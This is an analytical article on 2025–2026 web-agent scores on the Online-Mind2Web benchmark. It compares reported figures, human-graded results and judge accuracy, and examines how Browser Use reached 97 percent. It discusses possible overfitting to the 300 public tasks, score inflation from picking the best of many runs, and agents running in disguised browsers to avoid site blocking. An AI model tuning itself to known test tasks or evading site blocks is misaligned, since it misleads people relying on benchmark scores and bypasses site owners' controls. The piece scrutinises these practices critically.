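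According to Careerflow, the review costs $3,500 for 300 attempts, and part of the fee goes to the OSU NLP Group. That is more than seven times the average listed cost of a Princeton run. Every entry has the same graders, which is not true of any list of WebVoyager scores. However, the agent's developer pays the reviewer, and Careerflow's page includes a testimonial from a customer whose agent got a perfect score. Published records of every attempt would let outsiders check whether the reviewers are lenient.

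Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard contains at least one error. It lists ACT-2, a GPT-5.4-based agent from the company Enhans, at 57.3 percent, but the row's easy, medium and hard scores are identical to those that Steel.dev's *Leaderboard* gives for ACT-1, an Enhans agent from August 2025.

### TinyFish and GPT-5.4

The scores that companies advertised in early 2026 are harder to check. TinyFish is often listed at 81 percent. That number comes from TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%* and covers only the 74 hard tasks. On the full set of 300 tasks, the agent failed 40, so its overall score is 86.7 percent.

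TinyFish published the trace of every attempt and counted only the first try. It reports that one task failed because the data-science site Kaggle blocked the agent. A later try through a different server succeeded, but TinyFish didn't count it. TinyFish's post doesn't name the judge.

By July 2026, TinyFish's *Benchmarks* listed a score of 89.9 percent. One run on all 300 tasks can't produce this score, because 269 successes would be 89.7 percent and 270 would be 90.0. TinyFish must have used a shorter list of tasks, averaged several runs or cut off the last digit instead of rounding.

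OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports 92.8 percent for GPT-5.4 working from screenshots alone and 70.9 percent for the agent in its Atlas browser. Neither score is possible from a single run on 300 tasks. For example, 278 successes would give 92.7 percent and 279 would give 93.0. Three runs with 835 successes in 900 attempts would give 92.8, as would several shorter lists of tasks. OpenAI does not state the number of tasks or runs or identify the judge, and it has not published the attempts.

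In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3 percent on WebArena-Verified, the sandbox test, which checks what the agent changed on the site. It got this score even though it could read the page's code there as well as its screenshots.

Removed tasks seem to explain another pair of conflicting scores. Steel.dev lists Agent Browser Protocol, an open project running on Claude Opus 4.6, at 90.53 percent, while a comparison by Browser Use lists it at 86 percent. Both figures fit 258 completed tasks, out of 285 for the first and 300 for the second.

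### How Browser Use reached 97 percent

Browser Use completed 30 percent of the tasks when Xue and colleagues tested it in early 2025. A year later the company behind it reported 97 percent for Browser Use Cloud, its paid service. Müller explains the result in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. The agent attempted all 300 tasks and completed 291. The company published its prompts, results and judgments, and anyone with an account can repeat the run.

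Müller, one of the company's founders, says the biggest improvement came from changing the harness. The old harness let the model take actions such as clicking and typing. The new one also lets it write Python code that extracts data from the page's HTML. To find the cheapest of 200 products, for example, the agent can collect every price with one short program, while an agent that works from screenshots would have to scroll through the whole list.

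The company also ran the agent in browsers built to look like a person's, so that websites would block it less often. TinyFish lost 12 tasks, or four percentage points, to such blocks, which suggests how much they can affect a score. Avoiding blocks helps customers, but it does not show how well the model understands a page.

Third, the company automated its search for improvements. It gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a goal and access to the company's testing platform. In each cycle, Claude Code could study the recorded attempts, look for the cause of a failure, change the agent and test it again. Each session ran for 20 cycles without help, and many ran in parallel so the company could keep the best version. Müller told Claude Code to make large changes because variation between runs would hide the effect of small ones. Besides the switch to Python, most of the gain came from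 fixing hundreds of unusual cases.

Finally, Browser Use replaced WebJudge with its own judge, an agent built on Anthropic's software. Müller argues that WebJudge was built for agents that click, and that a judge which sees only screenshots will treat data extracted with code as invented. Müller says the team aligned the new judge with human verdicts but gives no agreement rate.

### Fitting an agent to 300 public tasks

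Hundreds of fixes aimed at one benchmark could produce an agent that is good at its 300 tasks but not much better at anything else. Müller writes that the search naturally tends to overfit, and that most of the work of merging its changes is rejecting solutions that suit only one task. The company also split its data and used only one part in the search. It then ran the agent on older sets of tasks that it had not used in the search, and scores rose on all of them.

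This is a serious answer, but Müller doesn't publish separate scores for unseen tasks, which would settle the matter. Müller also doesn't say whether the search had access to any of the 300 tasks. If it did, the 97 percent partly reflects tuning on the test tasks.

Choosing the best of many versions can also raise a score without overfitting to particular tasks. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all had a true success rate of 95 percent. By Miller's formula, one run on 300 tasks has a standard error of 1.3 points. The best of 20 runs would on average score about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, or roughly 97.3 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because repeated runs on the same tasks vary less than runs on new ones. There would be no such effect if the company chose a version first and then ran it again to get the published score.

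The leaderboard's ban on training doesn't clearly cover this kind of search, which changed the software around the model but not the model itself. A human engineer who reads failed attempts and fixes the harness does the same thing more slowly, and that isn't usually called training. But changing the harness can have a similar effect on the score to training.

TinyFish and Browser Use have published their attempts at all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Outsiders can check whether the attempts were scored correctly, but later developers also get a set of worked solutions.

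### Twelve tasks and 42 errors

Browser Use's 97 percent is ahead of GPT-5.4's 92.8 percent by about 12 tasks out of 300. WebJudge agrees with people 86 percent of the time on average, and a judge with that rate would disagree with them on about 42 of 300 attempts. The comparison between the two companies therefore depends on their judges, which are different and, in OpenAI's case, unknown.

Near the top of the scale, there is little room for errors in opposite directions to cancel out. Browser Use's judge passed 291 attempts and failed nine. If it had made 42 errors, at most nine of them could be good attempts that it failed, so at least 33 would be bad attempts that it passed. The true score would then be at most

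(291 − 33 + 9) / 300 = 0.89

A score of 97 percent can only be right if the judge is much more accurate than WebJudge was in the original study. That is plausible, because the judge is a newer model with more evidence to work from, and an agent that nearly always succeeds may be easier to grade. However, readers need the judge's agreement rate to assess the score, and it is not reported.

GPT-5.4 had about 278 passes and 22 failures, so with the same 42 errors its true score could be anywhere from about 79 to 93 percent.

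### Human-graded scores in 2026

Human reviewers provide the best evidence that agents can reach such scores. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (May 2026) describes a model that can run JavaScript on a page as well as click and type. In one of Yutori's examples, this cut data extraction from a crowded page from 22 steps to five. Yutori first measured 94.5 percent on Online-Mind2Web. In early July it reported that Careerflow and the OSU NLP Group had independently evaluated the agent and scored it at 97.3 percent.

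Navigator n1.5 writes code, as Browser Use's agent does, and people still accepted 292 of its 300 attempts. This result makes Browser Use's 97 percent score more believable but doesn't confirm it. It also shows that a company's own score can be too low.

The table lists the human-graded results by difficulty, in percent.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (April 2025) | 83.1 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 61.3 |
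| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (October 2025) | 77.1 | 71.3 | 55.4 | 69.0 |
| Navigator n1 (November 2025) | 90.1 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Navigator n1.5 (mid-2026) | 100 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Hark Handoff (2026) | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.7 |

Most of the progress came on the hard tasks. Operator had failed more than half of them, while Handoff, an agent from the company Hark, failed none. Handoff doesn't appear in the comparison that Yutori updated on July 20, so it probably joined the leaderboard later. Handoff is one task ahead of Navigator n1.5, a difference too small to be meaningful.

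Different people graded these agents, and the tasks changed slightly. Gemini's percentages fit the original mix of 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks. Navigator n1's fit a mix of 81, 143 and 76, as expected after the large task update of November 3, 2025. These changes are far too small to explain a rise of 36 points in just over a year.

A perfect score is harder to believe. In a February 5 post, Jain (2026) reported that the agent Blink had completed all 300 tasks, and Careerflow presents its review of the attempts as a case study. Blink isn't in Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard. About a month later, Browser Use said two of its own nine failures were on tasks that no browser agent could do: making the meme with a frog in the background and solving the chess puzzle. If both companies used the same list of tasks, either Blink found a way to do these two or its reviewers accepted something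 that Browser Use's judge didn't.

### After 97 percent

Yutori's July comparison also includes newer models from the large companies, but their scores were measured in three different ways. OpenAI reported 92.8 percent for GPT-5.4. Yutori measured 90.2 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 under the official guidelines. Browserbase measured 84.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 using its own automatic judge. Yutori marks all three scores as possibly not comparable with the official results. The list ends with models from mid-2026.

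Developers are also moving to other tests. Yutori's *Navigator API* page gives results for its newer model, Navigator n2, on OSWorld 2.0, WeaveBench and other tests of work on a whole computer, and mentions Online-Mind2Web only for n1.5. Yutori describes Online-Mind2Web as essentially solved. Müller wants tests with much larger tasks, such as extracting 1,000 products with their subpages and comparing them across several shops. No task on Online-Mind2Web is nearly that large, since even the hard ones were short enough for a person to finish by hand while an annotator counted the steps.
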